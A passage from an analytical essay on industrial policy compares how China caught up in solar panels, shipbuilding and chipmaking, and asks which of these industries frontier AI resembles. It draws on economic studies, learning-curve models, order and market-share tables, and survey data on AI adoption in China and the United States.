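A frontier lab also faces few of the obstacles that slow a hospital's adoption of AI. It can use its own tools immediately, employs people who understand them, and needs no regulator's approval to rewrite its training code. AI could therefore speed up the leading labs' research while the rest of the economy changes slowly. That would make it harder for followers to build frontier models, even if Ding is right that productivity depends on how widely a country uses the models it has.

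Some uses of AI need hardly any diffusion. An intelligence agency could use a single model, unavailable to its rivals, to find flaws in their software, even if no factory or school adopted it. A lead of a few months could matter a great deal for hacking, and perhaps for weapons design. Ding acknowledged in 2023 testimony that the theory applies less to ways of gaining influence other than productivity, such as scientific prestige.

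## Solar panels and shipbuilding

The countries in Ding's history were already close to the technological frontier when they put a new technology to wide use. People who expect scale to turn into leadership often cite solar panels and shipbuilding, where China started much further back. In both industries, Chinese firms began with cheap versions of products that others had invented, and they now supply most of the world market. Solar firms went on to set technical records. Shipyards have taken longer, and South Korean rivals still win most orders for large gas carriers, which are among the hardest merchant ships to build.

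### German buyers, Chinese factories

Germany did more than any other country to create a mass market for solar panels. From 2000, a law required grid companies to buy solar power at a fixed price for 20 years. After a revision in 2004, the owner of a small rooftop system earned about 57 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly three times what households paid for electricity. The rate for new systems fell every January, so buyers hurried to install panels before each cut. Columbia Business School noted a similar rush when China ended its own guaranteed prices.

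The German law paid for solar electricity regardless of where the panels were made, and Chinese entrepreneurs built factories to serve the new market. Suntech, in the eastern city of Wuxi, was among the first. From 2007, Chinese cities competed for such firms with cheap land, tax breaks and cash. *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Chinese solar output grew 76 percent a year between 2004 and 2013, or about 160-fold in total. In 2010 Chinese factories made close to half of the world's solar cells, the units that turn light into current, but China installed only about 3 percent of the world's new panels, while Germany installed about two fifths.

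German manufacturers did well at first, and in 2008 Q-Cells was the world's largest maker of solar cells. It filed for insolvency in April 2012, and the South Korean group Hanwha bought it and ended its cell production in Germany three years later. SolarWorld, another large German producer, failed in 2017 and again in 2018. The European Union placed duties on Chinese panels in 2013, too late to help Q-Cells. By 2021 China made more than 80 percent of the world's cells, according to figures that Banares-Sanchez and colleagues charted.

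Germany's early, generously subsidized adoption of solar panels did not keep panel manufacturing in the country. Germany still has strong solar research at institutes such as Fraunhofer ISE, and its machine builders sold equipment to the Chinese factories. But panels are cheap to ship, so the subsidy for German users went to whichever firm made panels at the lowest price. Germany might have kept more of its factories if it had supported production as heavily as Chinese cities did. The case is evidence against the claim that adoption is sufficient, but weaker evidence on whether adoption helps when users buy from domestic firms.

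Chinese factories depended on foreign buyers, too. After the financial crisis, European governments cut their solar subsidies, the United States and the EU raised tariffs, and the value of Chinese exports fell sharply. China's central and provincial governments responded by paying for installation at home. In 2023 China installed 217 gigawatts of solar capacity, about as much as the rest of the world combined. China became the largest user of solar panels only after it had become the largest maker, whereas in a strategy built on adoption, use is supposed to come first.

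### The learning curve

The usual explanation for falling panel prices is the learning curve. In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a steady percentage each time total output doubled. Economists write the relationship as

C(x) = C₀ × (x / x₀)^(−b)

Here x is cumulative output, C(x) is the cost of the next unit, and C₀ is the cost when cumulative output was x₀. The exponent b determines how quickly the cost falls, with each doubling of x lowering it by the fraction 1 − 2^(−b), known as the learning rate.

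With a learning rate of 20 percent, b is about 0.32. A panel that costs $100 to make at the start costs $80 after cumulative output doubles once, $64 after two doublings and $51.20 after three. After ten doublings, the factory has made 1,024 times its starting total, and the panel costs 0.8^10 × $100, or $10.74.

An industry's growth rate determines how long the ten doublings take. An industry that expands by 76 percent a year doubles its cumulative output about every 15 months and completes ten doublings in roughly 12 years. One that has long grown by 3 percent a year needs about 23 years for a single doubling. A newcomer can therefore move down the curve very fast in a young industry, but not in an old one, where almost all the learning took place before it arrived.

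Solar prices fell even faster than the example suggests. Between 2004 and 2019 the world's installed capacity grew 173-fold, or about 7.4 doublings, and the price of panels fell by 91 percent. At a 20 percent learning rate, it would have fallen by only 81 percent. The actual decline was about 28 percent per doubling. Some of it probably had little to do with learning, since Chinese subsidies lowered producers' costs and a crowded market reduced their profits.

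The curve also doesn't show whether rising output caused prices to fall. Lower prices attract more buyers, so output would rise as prices fell even if manufacturers learned nothing from production. To find out whether support for the industry produced the progress, researchers need to compare places that received it with similar places that did not.

### Subsidies in 43 cities

China has both kinds of place, because its cities chose their own solar policies and started them in different years. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues searched a database of Chinese laws and regulations, read every solar policy, and kept the 78 city policies that offered a specific subsidy. Of these, 61 paid for installation, 27 for production and 12 for research, and some covered more than one. By 2020, 43 of China's 358 city regions had adopted at least one. The researchers traced 1,718 solar manufacturers and added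 up their patents, revenue, capacity and exports by city.

Cities that subsidise solar firms may already have a growing solar industry, so simply comparing them with other cities would be misleading. The researchers instead used a method called synthetic difference-in-differences. They grouped the subsidised cities by the year their subsidies began and compared each group with cities that never offered a subsidy, weighted so that their combined trend matched the group's trend before the policy began. The estimated effect is the gap that opened afterwards.

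On average, a subsidy raised annual patent filings by a city's solar firms about 64 percent, from 13.1 to 21.5, and the effect lasted at least 13 years. The type of subsidy mattered a great deal. The table shows the estimates as rough multiples of what would have happened without the policy.

| Outcome for a city's solar firms | Installation subsidy | Production subsidy | Production and research subsidies |
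|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 1.3 times | 2.4 times | 2.9 times |
| Number of firms | 1.0 times | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Revenue | 1.1 times | 5.9 times | 12 times |

None of the installation effects is large enough to rule out chance. This is because a city that pays residents to put up panels can't make them buy from local factories, so much of the money goes to manufacturers elsewhere in China, the same problem that hurt Germany. Installation subsidies were, however, the only one of the three kinds to reduce local air pollution.

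Production subsidies raised patenting even though they paid only for output. To see whether this was learning by doing, the researchers trained a program to identify patents on manufacturing processes, such as ways to reduce errors or prepare a design for mass production, and found that those patents rose as well. Knowledge also spread between cities. A city's solar firms filed about 45 percent more patents when a neighbouring city introduced a subsidy.

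The researchers then modelled the whole country to check that the subsidised cities had not simply taken business from others. In the model, local subsidies account for about 45 percent of the growth in solar innovation between 2006 and 2020, 38 percent of the growth in revenue and half of the fall in prices. Each dollar of subsidy produced about $1.65 in benefits for China, or roughly double that including avoided carbon emissions.

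In the model, revenue and innovation rise by about 270 percent even without subsidies, mostly because demand for energy was growing in China and abroad. Demand therefore mattered for the industry as a whole, although a single city could not capture it by subsidising its own users. Comparing cities also provides little evidence about national installation subsidies, because they reached cities in both groups.

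According to the model, a research-heavy mix of subsidies would have raised the gain in consumer welfare from 12 percent to 52 percent on the same budget. This is the least certain of the results. No city offered research subsidies without production subsidies, so the researchers had to rely on the model's assumptions to separate the two effects.

### From cheap panels to record cells

A solar cell's efficiency is the share of sunlight's energy it turns into electricity, and independent laboratories certify the records. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues wrote in a March 2026 column that Chinese entrants set none of these records before 2005 and now set almost half. In 2014 Trina Solar, based in Changzhou, set a record for cells made from multicrystalline silicon, then the cheaper of the two main types. In November 2022 LONGi, based in Xi'an, reached 26.81 percent and took the overall record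 for silicon cells from the Japanese company Kaneka.

Higher volume leads to better technology partly because large producers can spread the fixed cost of research over more panels. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues estimate that a firm that innovates becomes about 6 percent more productive. A research project that costs 20 million yuan and cuts production costs by 5.5 percent would take almost four years to pay for itself at a firm that spends 100 million yuan a year on production, but under five months at a firm that spends a billion. As Chinese manufacturers grew, research that had been too expensive for them became profitable.

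Engineers also learned from large production lines where cells lost efficiency and which laboratory designs they could make cheaply. The first Chinese innovations were small process improvements, and frontier work came later.

Foreign science also helped. Suntech's founder, Shi Zhengrong, had trained at the University of New South Wales in Australia, where researchers developed the PERC cell design in the 1980s. Chinese manufacturers made it the industry standard about three decades later. They could lead in the basic technology without having invented it, but only with people who understood it.

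### What the shipyard subsidies bought

Japan subsidised its shipyards after the Second World War, and South Korea did the same in the 1970s and 1980s. China, which took the lead next, made less than a tenth of the world's ships around 2000. It named shipbuilding a strategic industry in its 2006 Five-Year Plan and was the world's largest shipbuilder by 2009.

Trade agreements forbid many direct subsidies, so governments rarely publish them. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, estimated China's shipbuilding subsidies from how shipyards behaved. They used Chinese firms' accounts and quarterly orders for bulk carriers, tankers and container ships at 266 Chinese, 108 Japanese and 46 South Korean shipyards from 1998 to 2013.

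In their model, each yard chooses every quarter how many ships to build, knowing that more ships on the market mean lower prices. It then decides whether to close and, if it stays open, how much to invest in equipment that makes future ships cheaper to build. Possible new owners compare the cost of opening a yard with the profits they expect. The economists inferred costs from the choices firms made. They treated a drop in Chinese costs after the policies began as a subsidy if steel prices, equipment and other factors did not explain it.

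By this method, China's support for shipbuilding between 2006 and 2013 came to 624 billion yuan, or $91 billion, nearly half of the industry's revenue in those years. About 431 billion yuan went to help new shipyards open, 156 billion to production and 37 billion to investment. The method would also count an unrelated fall in costs as a subsidy, but the estimates for production support held up when the researchers compared China directly with its rivals.

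Government support raised investment in Chinese shipbuilding by 140 percent and the entry of new firms by 120 percent. In the model, 143 yards opened during the period, compared with 64 without subsidies. China's share of the world market reached 42 percent instead of 29. But only 30 percent of the extra Chinese output added to the world's supply of ships. The rest replaced ships that Japanese and South Korean yards would have built.

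Every 100 yuan of subsidy raised the lifetime profits of Chinese shipyards by only 18 yuan. The money attracted small, inefficient firms, many of which sat idle when orders dried up after the financial crisis. When the researchers simulated each type of subsidy alone, help for new yards returned 32 yuan per 100, compared with 50 for production subsidies and 74 for investment subsidies. Efficient yards took up most of the production and investment subsidies. The government also reduced the returns by handing out 90 percent of the money during the boom of 2006 to 2008, when expansion was most expensive.

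The contrast with solar is smaller than it appears, because the $1.65 per dollar for solar is added revenue and the 18 yuan is added profit. Measured by revenue, production and investment subsidies brought shipyards about 1.5 yuan for each yuan spent. Help for new yards failed even by that measure. Shipyard profits also leave out other gains for China. The larger world fleet lowered freight rates and raised Chinese trade by an estimated $144 billion a year, and the yards that build both merchant ships and warships delivered more of each.

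Shipbuilding differs from solar much more in what the firms learned. Barwick and colleagues tested whether a yard's costs fell as its own past output or the whole Chinese industry's output grew. Costs fell in neither case and tended to rise slightly. Bulk carriers and tankers are simple ships that yards had known how to build for decades, so there was little left to learn from building more of them.

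### From bulk carriers to gas carriers

That result doesn't cover the ships that matter most for technical leadership. Barwick and colleagues say in a footnote that Chinese yards may have learned from building the newest types, such as very large container ships and liquefied natural gas (LNG) carriers, for which Japanese and South Korean firms held most of the patents and know-how. Chinese yards received too few orders for these ships in those years to test this.

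An LNG carrier holds its cargo at about −162°C, so it needs special tanks and insulation. Its owner loses money on gas that boils off. Global Times' *Chinese ship-owner CMES holds vessel-naming ceremony in South Korea* (2026) describes a 174,000-cubic-metre ship from South Korea's Samsung Heavy Industries that loses at most 0.085 percent of its cargo a day, or about 148 cubic metres. A buyer who doubts a yard's welding has good reason to pay more for a ship from another yard.

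Recent order figures come from the shipping-data firm Clarksons Research, as reported in *K조선 간판 ‘LNG 운반선’ 10월 수주, 중국에 밀렸다* (박, 2026), a Busan newspaper article. Shares of all orders are measured by tonnage, with more weight given to complicated ships.

| Measure, 2026 | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| All new ship orders, January to October | 76.6% | 14.9% |
| Ships on order at the end of October | 68.2% | 16.8% |
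| Large LNG carrier orders, January to October | 42.1% (32 ships) | 57.9% (44 ships) |

China's share of LNG carrier orders has grown very quickly. It took only three orders in 2025, then won five of the seven placed worldwide in October 2026. By early December, its share of all ship orders was close to 80 percent, according to *韓 선박 수주량 26% 증가했지만…中 점유율 80% 육박* (한, 2026).

Two facts are evidence against the idea that Chinese yards learned to build gas carriers by building bulk carriers. China's leading builder of gas carriers, the state-owned Hudong-Zhonghua yard in Shanghai, delivered the country's first LNG carrier in 2008, before most of the subsidised newcomers had built much. Many of those newcomers then disappeared, and the number of active Chinese shipyards fell by almost half between 2009 and 2020.

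Orders for gas carriers themselves did more. *韓 강점 LNG선도 中 추격 거세⋯"기술 격차 벌려야* (최, 2026) reports that Chinese yards' early LNG orders came mostly from Chinese buyers, who had a reason to accept an inexperienced builder. Between 2022 and 2024 Qatar ordered more than 120 LNG carriers for a large expansion of its gas exports. Some of those orders went to Chinese yards, giving them a record to show other customers. Four more Chinese builders have since won LNG orders. One of them, China Merchants Heavy Industries, has delivered the country's first 180,000-cubic-metre LNG carrier, according to The Maritime Executive's *China Delivers Its Largest LNG Carrier*.

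Building ordinary ships at scale may still have helped indirectly, through cheaper steel and parts, a larger workforce and state banks used to lending to ship buyers. South Korea's largest shipbuilding group attributes the Chinese gains to low prices and projects that involve Chinese cargo owners. Full order books may be another reason. Zou (2026), in *China Dominates as Global Shipbuilding Orderbook Hits Record*, reported in November that some yards had work stretching towards 2030, so a buyer in a hurry may order from whichever yard has a free berth.

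A country can also win orders without leading in the technology. Lee Eun-chang, a researcher at a South Korean industrial institute, credits his country's position to better propulsion and to systems that turn boiled-off gas back into liquid. Even China Merchants Energy Shipping, a large Chinese shipowner, ordered six LNG carriers from Samsung for its Qatari contract, and four larger ones from Hudong-Zhonghua. But the tanks on South Korean ships use a design from the French company GTT, which South Korean officials want to replace with a domestic one.

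### How volume became skill

Solar manufacturers took the decisive step when they used their production experience and revenue to improve the product they were already selling. City subsidies sped this up, especially where they paid for research as well as output. Trina set its record for the cheaper type of cell about twelve years after Suntech's first production line opened in 2002, and LONGi set its overall record about twenty years after that line opened.

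In shipbuilding, the decisive step was a run of orders for difficult ships from customers willing to risk a new builder. China took 18 years to go from its first LNG carrier to about two fifths of the world's orders, and it still lacks the technical lead. South Korea had followed a similar path. Hyundai delivered its first large ships in 1974 and the country's first LNG carrier twenty years later, for a national gas company that wanted its ships built at home.

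Users in both industries contributed money and sometimes patience, but the learning happened in the firms that made the products, as it did with Tesla's cars. Cursor, by contrast, also learned from its users.

The two cases also make the strategy look better than it is, because people cite them for having succeeded. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2024), in *Industrial Policy*, compared shipbuilding programmes in several countries and found mixed results, sometimes even on growth. Britain nationalised most of its shipbuilding industry in 1977 and Sweden spent heavily on its yards, but both countries lost nearly all of their merchant shipbuilding.

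## Semiconductors, and which of the three industries AI resembles

A company trying to catch up in solar cells faces a leader that improves slowly. Kaneka set an efficiency record of about 26.7 percent for silicon cells in 2017, and LONGi beat it five years later by about a tenth of a percentage point. Physics limits ordinary silicon cells to a little over 29 percent, so no leader can get far ahead.

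Chipmakers that are behind have to catch up with a leader that keeps advancing. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production of its 7-nanometre generation in 2018, 5-nanometre in 2020, 3-nanometre in 2022 and 2-nanometre in 2025. (These names no longer refer to the size of any part of the chip.) A follower that took five years to match the 2018 generation would still have been two generations behind.

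Chipmakers also start a new round of learning with each generation. A factory prints many chips at once on a silicon disc called a wafer, and the yield is the share that work. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) notes that as many as 90 percent of a new memory chip's early copies can be faulty, and that experience can bring this below 10 percent. If the cost of a wafer stays the same, that change cuts the cost of each working chip to about a ninth.

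### What memory makers learned from each other

Irwin and Klenow studied DRAM, the standard working memory in computers. They had quarterly sales from 1974 to 1992 for 32 firms and seven generations of chip, from 4K (about 4,000 bits) to 16M (about 16 million). They did not know the firms' costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares, assuming that firms with larger shares earned larger margins. In their main model, a firm with 18 percent of the market had a cost equal to 90 percent of the price. They calculated this cost after subtracting the later savings a firm expects from the practice it gets now, which is why a firm may sell its first chips at a loss.

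They then estimated how cost fell with experience, which they defined as

E = Qᵢ + α(Q_c − Qᵢ) + γ(Q_w − Q_c)

Here Qᵢ is the firm's own cumulative output, Q_c is its country's and Q_w is the world's. A firm would learn only from its own chips if α and γ were zero, and as much from a rival's chip as from one of its own if both were one.

Cost fell about 20 percent with each doubling of experience. On average, a firm learned 28 to 32 percent as much from a rival's chip as from one of its own, with little difference between domestic and foreign rivals. These estimates of learning from rivals come from a simplified version of the model, because the full version's estimates were too imprecise to use.

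Experience with one generation clearly helped with the next in only two of seven cases. A leader's advantage could therefore disappear within a product cycle of three to five years, which gave newcomers regular chances to enter. Seven firms started selling DRAM at the 64K generation, and five left. But a government that paid for its firms' success in one generation might have to pay again for the next. Of the 32 firms, only Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and Texas Instruments sold all seven generations.

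### Japan's joint research programme

Japan's government had managed the import of chip technology since the 1950s. Its industry ministry, MITI, decided which firms could license foreign inventions. MITI forced changes in favour of the Japanese firm in 40 percent of the agreements it reviewed, according to *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026).

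From 1976 to 1980 MITI ran the VLSI project with Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. VLSI stands for "very large scale integration", which means putting a great many transistors on one chip. The project cost about 70 billion yen, and the government paid roughly 40 percent. Much of the research concerned manufacturing, including the machines that print circuits. The state telephone company, NTT, also passed its designs and production methods for 64K and 256K memory chips to other Japanese firms at little cost. By the end of 1981, Japanese companies had about 70 percent of the world market for 64K chips, and in 1985 Intel stopped making DRAM.

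Research spending and shared technology did the most to help Japanese firms catch up. Japanese firms learned about as much from each chip they made as other firms did. For the 1M generation, Irwin and Klenow estimated a learning rate of 17.7 percent for Japanese firms and 16.7 percent for everyone else.

Japan made huge numbers of calculators and televisions, so the firms could sell chips in volume at home. All five companies in the project also made computers or other electronics, so their chip engineers had demanding customers within the same company. In AI, the closest equivalents are ByteDance and Alibaba, which put their own models into their own products.

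South Korean firms overtook the Japanese in memory during the 1990s, and Elpida, the last big Japanese DRAM maker, filed for bankruptcy in 2012.

### South Korea's entry

South Korea named semiconductors as a strategic product in its plan for 1977 to 1981, when income per person was $459, about the same as in Guatemala. The government set up an industrial estate for chips and computers, protected the home market and founded a research institute, ETRI, which worked with the country's conglomerates. Goldberg and colleagues cite evidence that the state paid for most of the country's semiconductor research through the 1980s.

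Foreign technology was just as important. Samsung licensed a 64K design from the American company Micron and announced its own version in 1983. Between 1983 and 1985, Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai made 22 technology alliances, mostly with American firms, and each bought companies in the United States to gain engineers and access to the market. Trade policy also helped the Korean firms. In 1986 the United States pressed Japan into an agreement that led Japanese firms to cut output. Irwin and Klenow estimate that the agreement had the same effect on older memory chips as a 25 percent rise in Japanese costs. By the early 1990s Samsung was the world's largest seller of DRAM.

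South Korean firms sold most of their memory chips abroad, so wide use at home cannot explain their success. Home demand did help South Korea learn to design telephone exchanges, because a single public buyer made sharing technology and training a condition of its orders. The communications ministry controlled what the country's telephone network bought, and it persuaded foreign suppliers such as Ericsson to hand over some of their technology and train ETRI's staff. ETRI then designed an exchange suited to countries with large rural populations.

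### Taiwan and the founding of TSMC

Taiwan had mostly small and medium-sized firms, so its government took on much of the risk. In the mid-1970s it licensed technology from the American company RCA and built a public pilot plant. Its researchers moved on to more advanced chips, and the government transferred the results to the private sector through licences and new companies. These companies included United Microelectronics (UMC), founded in 1980, and TSMC, founded in 1987 with the Dutch company Philips as a large shareholder and source of technology.

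TSMC makes chips that other companies design, a business known as a foundry. Its arrival let engineers start a chip company without the billions needed for a factory. Bown and Wang (2024) describe this split between design and manufacture as one of the main traits of the modern industry. Goldberg and colleagues report that about 90 percent of semiconductor firms now have no factory of their own.

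Wide use of chips in Taiwan had little to do with TSMC's rise. The company began with public research and licensed technology. Foreign customers such as Apple and Nvidia then ordered the newest chips it could make and worked with its engineers to get them right. Demanding buyers had also mattered from the beginning of the industry. In 1965 the American military bought 72 percent of the integrated circuits produced, and it required contractors to share technology.

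### How much foundries learn across borders

Goldberg and colleagues, in a working paper first released in 2024, measured learning among foundries much as Irwin and Klenow had among memory makers. They used 17,089 survey responses from chip designers about their orders between 2004 and 2019, covering about a fifth of the wafers bought by companies without factories. The data include each order's price, quantity, technical features and country of manufacture. They treated each country as a single foundry, which is close to the truth for Taiwan (TSMC) and China (SMIC), and used a model of competition to infer costs from prices.

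If they let a foundry learn only from its own output of the same generation of chip, its cost fell just 4.5 percent per doubling. Adding its experience with other generations raised the figure to 12.4 percent, and adding output in other countries raised it to 22.3 percent. In this last version, experience is

own output of this generation + 0.18 × own output of other generations + 0.14 × other countries' output of this generation

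and cost is proportional to experience raised to the power −0.36. The foundry learns about seven times as much from a wafer of its own as from a foreign one, but there are many more foreign wafers.

Suppose the leader has made 500,000 wafers of one generation, other foreign foundries have made 500,000 more, and a newcomer has made 10,000. The newcomer's experience is 10,000 + 0.14 × 1,000,000, or 150,000, and the leader's is about 571,000. Leaving older generations aside, the newcomer's cost is about 60 percent higher than the leader's. If the newcomer learned nothing from foreign foundries, its cost would be more than four times the leader's.

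The economists' method of detecting foreign learning is the weak point. New entrants charged less than the pioneers had at first, and in the economists' model, part of this difference comes from what the entrants learned from others. Early subsidies could also explain the lower prices. The economists cannot rule this out for China, but they found similar prices in other follower countries.

Goldberg and colleagues also treated any unexplained cost advantage over Taiwan as a sign of subsidy. By this measure, subsidies lowered costs by 6.8 percent in Japan, 6.6 percent in South Korea, 6.3 percent in China and 4.3 percent in the United States. Their count of government programmes from 2010 to 2022 came to $51 per $1,000 of average annual output in South Korea and $42 in China. Both comparisons are rough, and the Chinese spending figures are especially uncertain. The size of China's subsidies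 doesn't explain why it remains behind. Goldberg and colleagues stress access to technology instead. Outside the United States, they found no country that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign help.

### China's fund and SMIC

China had tried to build a chip industry since the 1960s, often through joint ventures with foreign firms. Goldberg and colleagues favour an explanation by the political scientist John Minnich, who argues that until the 2010s China assembled electronics for export but bought too few for its own use to bargain for technology. A growing home market strengthened its position. This is the best argument from the chip industry's history that wide use leads to capability, but it depends on foreign firms being free to sell what China wants.

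In 2014 the government set up the National Integrated Circuit Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, which buys stakes in chip companies. Goldberg and colleagues put its size at $47 billion. The government added a third round of 344 billion yuan in 2024, and provinces also spent heavily.

SMIC, China's largest foundry, now has plenty of demand. Its revenue reached $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a third more than a year earlier, and its factories ran at 97.3 percent of capacity, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that Chinese customers provided 90.8 percent of its sales. The AI boom contributed, but the AI-related orders that SMIC's co-chief executive singled out were for power, controller and speciality memory chips. These go into AI equipment and are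 much easier to make than the processors that train models.

SMIC cannot buy ASML's newest lithography machines, which print the circuits, so it makes the finest layers in several passes on older machines. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC has advanced using equipment bought before 2022 and some Chinese-made tools.

SMIC uses its best-known process, N+3, to make the Kirin 9030 chip for Huawei's Mate 80 phones. SemiAnalysis took the chip apart and found its density similar to that of TSMC's N6 process, a refined version of TSMC's 7-nanometre generation. SMIC fits 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre and TSMC 107.7 million, according to 虎嗅网's *SemiAnalysis公开麒麟9030拆解报告* (2026). But SMIC needs many more printing steps, so its process is less mature and costs more. Notebookcheck reports that the chip's main processor core uses about 4.5 watts, while Apple's small cores outperform it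 on some tasks using about one watt.

| TSMC process | TSMC's start | Closest SMIC process in a Huawei phone | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-nanometre (N7) | 2018 | 2023 | 5 years |
| Refined 7-nanometre (N6) | Late 2020 | Late 2025 | 5 years |
| 5-nanometre (N5) | 2020 | None by December 2026 | Over 6 years |

According to TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, N+3 is still well short of the 5-nanometre processes at TSMC and Samsung. SMIC could in theory reach TSMC's 5-nanometre density without better machines, but 虎嗅网 expects that step to be much harder than the last one. Huawei has meanwhile begun to stack parts of a processor, which shortens the wires between them. Chu (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*, described the first flagship phone chip made fully this way in October. Richard Yu, Huawei's head of consumer products, acknowledged that the company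 still faces constraints, according to AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026).

State money built much of this capacity, and home demand keeps it full. Part of that demand exists because the export controls pushed Chinese customers towards domestic suppliers. So far neither the money nor the demand has shortened the lag. SMIC might have done much better with ASML's newest machines, so its record is clearer evidence of how much a rival's control of equipment matters than of whether subsidies work.

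### Solar panels, ships, chips and AI compared

Frontier AI resembles a different industry depending on the feature.

| Feature | Solar panels | Ships | Chips | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the frontier | Small gains over years | Slow, over decades | A new generation every two to five years | New leading models every few months |
| Buyers accept a cheaper product slightly behind | Yes | Yes for bulk carriers, less for gas carriers | Yes for ordinary chips, less for the best phones and data centres | Yes for routine work, less for long or difficult tasks |
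| Followers can buy or copy know-how | Yes | Mostly, through hired experts and licensed designs | Only if foreign partners allow it | Largely, through published methods, open weights and distillation |
| A rival controls a key input | No | No | Yes, lithography machines | Yes, advanced chips |
| What volume improves | Cost and quality | Little for simple ships, quality for gas carriers | Yield and cost, mostly within a generation | Cost of serving users, and quality if the developer can learn from their sessions |

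The most important difference between AI and solar is that a rival controls the chips. Suntech and its competitors could buy production machines from German firms that were glad to sell them. Chinese AI labs depend on processors that the United States restricts, and the domestic replacements depend on SMIC's older machines. AI therefore shares much of the chip industry's problem.

The lag is much shorter in AI than in chipmaking because know-how is easier to copy. SMIC is five or more years behind TSMC, while Chinese models trail the best American ones by months. A foundry can't download a rival's process, because much of it consists of settings, materials and habits in one particular factory. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that some knowledge is lost even when a company moves a new process to another of its own sites. An AI lab can read a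 paper about a better training method and test it the same week, or train on a stronger model's answers. But this copying depends on the leading labs continuing to publish and to sell access.

### Cheap open models as the new solar panels

The comparison with solar works best for cheap open-weight models. Slightly less efficient panels can produce the same amount of electricity if the owner buys a few more, and a model that is a few months old can still summarise a contract. Both products are cheap and easy to ship, so Chinese producers can win customers in countries that did nothing to help those producers.

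Solar manufacturers and open-weight labs earn money differently. Trina sold every panel it made, and a larger business let it spread the cost of research over more sales. Moonshot can charge for Kimi only when customers use its own service or pay for a licence, since anyone can run a free copy. If a lab sold tokens at Kimi K2.5's price of $1.20 per million and kept 20 percent, or 24 cents, after paying for chips and staff, it would have to sell about 11 trillion tokens a day to fund $1 billion of training a year. That is roughly a quarter of what Fireworks processes for all its customers. Low prices helped Chinese solar firms reach the frontier because they were paid for each unit. An open-weight lab's models could dominate world use without earning the lab enough to train its next one.

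The other difference is how fast the frontier moves. Chinese solar firms took 12 to 20 years to go from a first production line to setting records, and the frontier hardly moved in that time. If an AI lab took even two years to turn its sales into a better model, the frontier would have advanced by several releases.

Gas carriers are a better example of how demand can improve an industry. Chinese yards improved when customers gave them difficult orders and accepted the risk of using a new builder. A hospital or bank would help a Chinese lab in a similar way if it paid the lab to automate a long, complicated job and stayed with it through early failures. But AI Plus counts how many people and firms use AI, so an office that drafts letters with a free model counts as much as that hospital or bank.

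### Training without a production line

Unlike solar cells, ships and chips, AI models are not made on production lines. A chip factory makes thousands of copies of the same design, and every faulty one helps engineers find out what went wrong. A lab carries out each large training run once, gets a single set of weights, and has usually changed the model's size, data or design by the next run. It can copy the finished weights for almost nothing, but it learns nothing about training by doing so.

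Labs still learn from experience, but they gain it from training runs, which need chips. A lab that has trained four large models will double its experience in two years if it trains two a year, but in four years if it can train only one a year. Moonshot expects this kind of slowdown if it loses its foreign computing power. More Chinese users would help it train faster only if they brought in money and Moonshot could spend it on chips.

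The data centres that serve AI users are a kind of production line. They produce trillions of tokens a day, and engineers can test small changes on real traffic and see at once whether they save time or memory. This is learning by doing in the ordinary sense, and it mainly lowers the cost of each answer. A lab that halves that cost can free chips for training.

Reinforcement learning brings the two activities closer together. Cursor's five-hour cycle of use, scoring and retraining looks much more like a chip factory's work on yield than like a single large training run. If more of a model's quality comes from this stage, volume will matter more, and AI will look more like solar. Even then, the gain goes to developers who run the service themselves and have enough chips to retrain often, and OpenAI and Anthropic meet those conditions at least as well as any Chinese lab.

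## Adoption and model quality compared across countries

If heavy use of AI leads to better models, the countries that use it most should be gaining on the leading labs. Checking this requires measuring how much each country uses AI and how far its best models trail the frontier, and analysts disagree about both.

### Who uses AI most

CSIS compared three surveys of AI adoption in China and the United States. The software company SAS put China ahead in 2024, the consultancy McKinsey found the two about level in early 2025, and Microsoft put China well behind later that year. The table replaces Microsoft's 2025 figures with newer ones from its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and adds CSIS's count of factory robots.

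| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations using generative AI (SAS, 2024) | 83% | 65% |
| Respondents using AI for work (McKinsey, 2025; Greater China and North America) | 56% | 57% |
| People aged 15 to 64 using generative AI (Microsoft, early 2026) | 16.4% | 31.3% |
| Factory robots in operation (2024) | 2,027,200 | 393,700 |

The surveys disagree mainly because they count different things. An organisation can count as a user as soon as one team tries AI. Suppose every firm has 1,000 staff, and 83 of 100 Chinese firms have 50 AI users each, while 65 of 100 American firms have 200 each. More Chinese firms would use AI, but only about 4 percent of the Chinese workers would, against 13 percent of the American workers. SAS itself found American firms slightly ahead in fully implementing AI.

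McKinsey's totals also don't show that respondents in Greater China were more likely than those in North America to use AI regularly only for work (25 versus 15 percent) and less likely to use it both at work and privately (31 versus 42 percent).

Microsoft estimates AI use from data its own products collect, adjusted for each country's devices, internet access and population. Its figure for China is probably too low. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) warns that coverage is limited in parts of China and that the measure leaves out AI built into other software. CSIS's head count implies about 977 million working-age Chinese, so Microsoft's 16.4 percent is about 160 million people. Doubao alone had 155 million users, by Huxiu's figures, and many people in China use other chatbots. But even if Microsoft missed half of China's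 users, the country's rate of use would only match that of the United States.

China has five times as many robots as the United States, but it also has more than four times as many working-age people. It has about 2.1 robots per 1,000 working-age people, compared with 1.8 in the United States. Many factory robots repeat programmed movements, so they are better evidence of automation than of AI.

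The number of AI users probably matters more for training data than the percentage of the population using AI. Microsoft estimates that China has about 160 million users and the United States about 69 million. American labs make up the difference abroad, where most of ChatGPT's users live.

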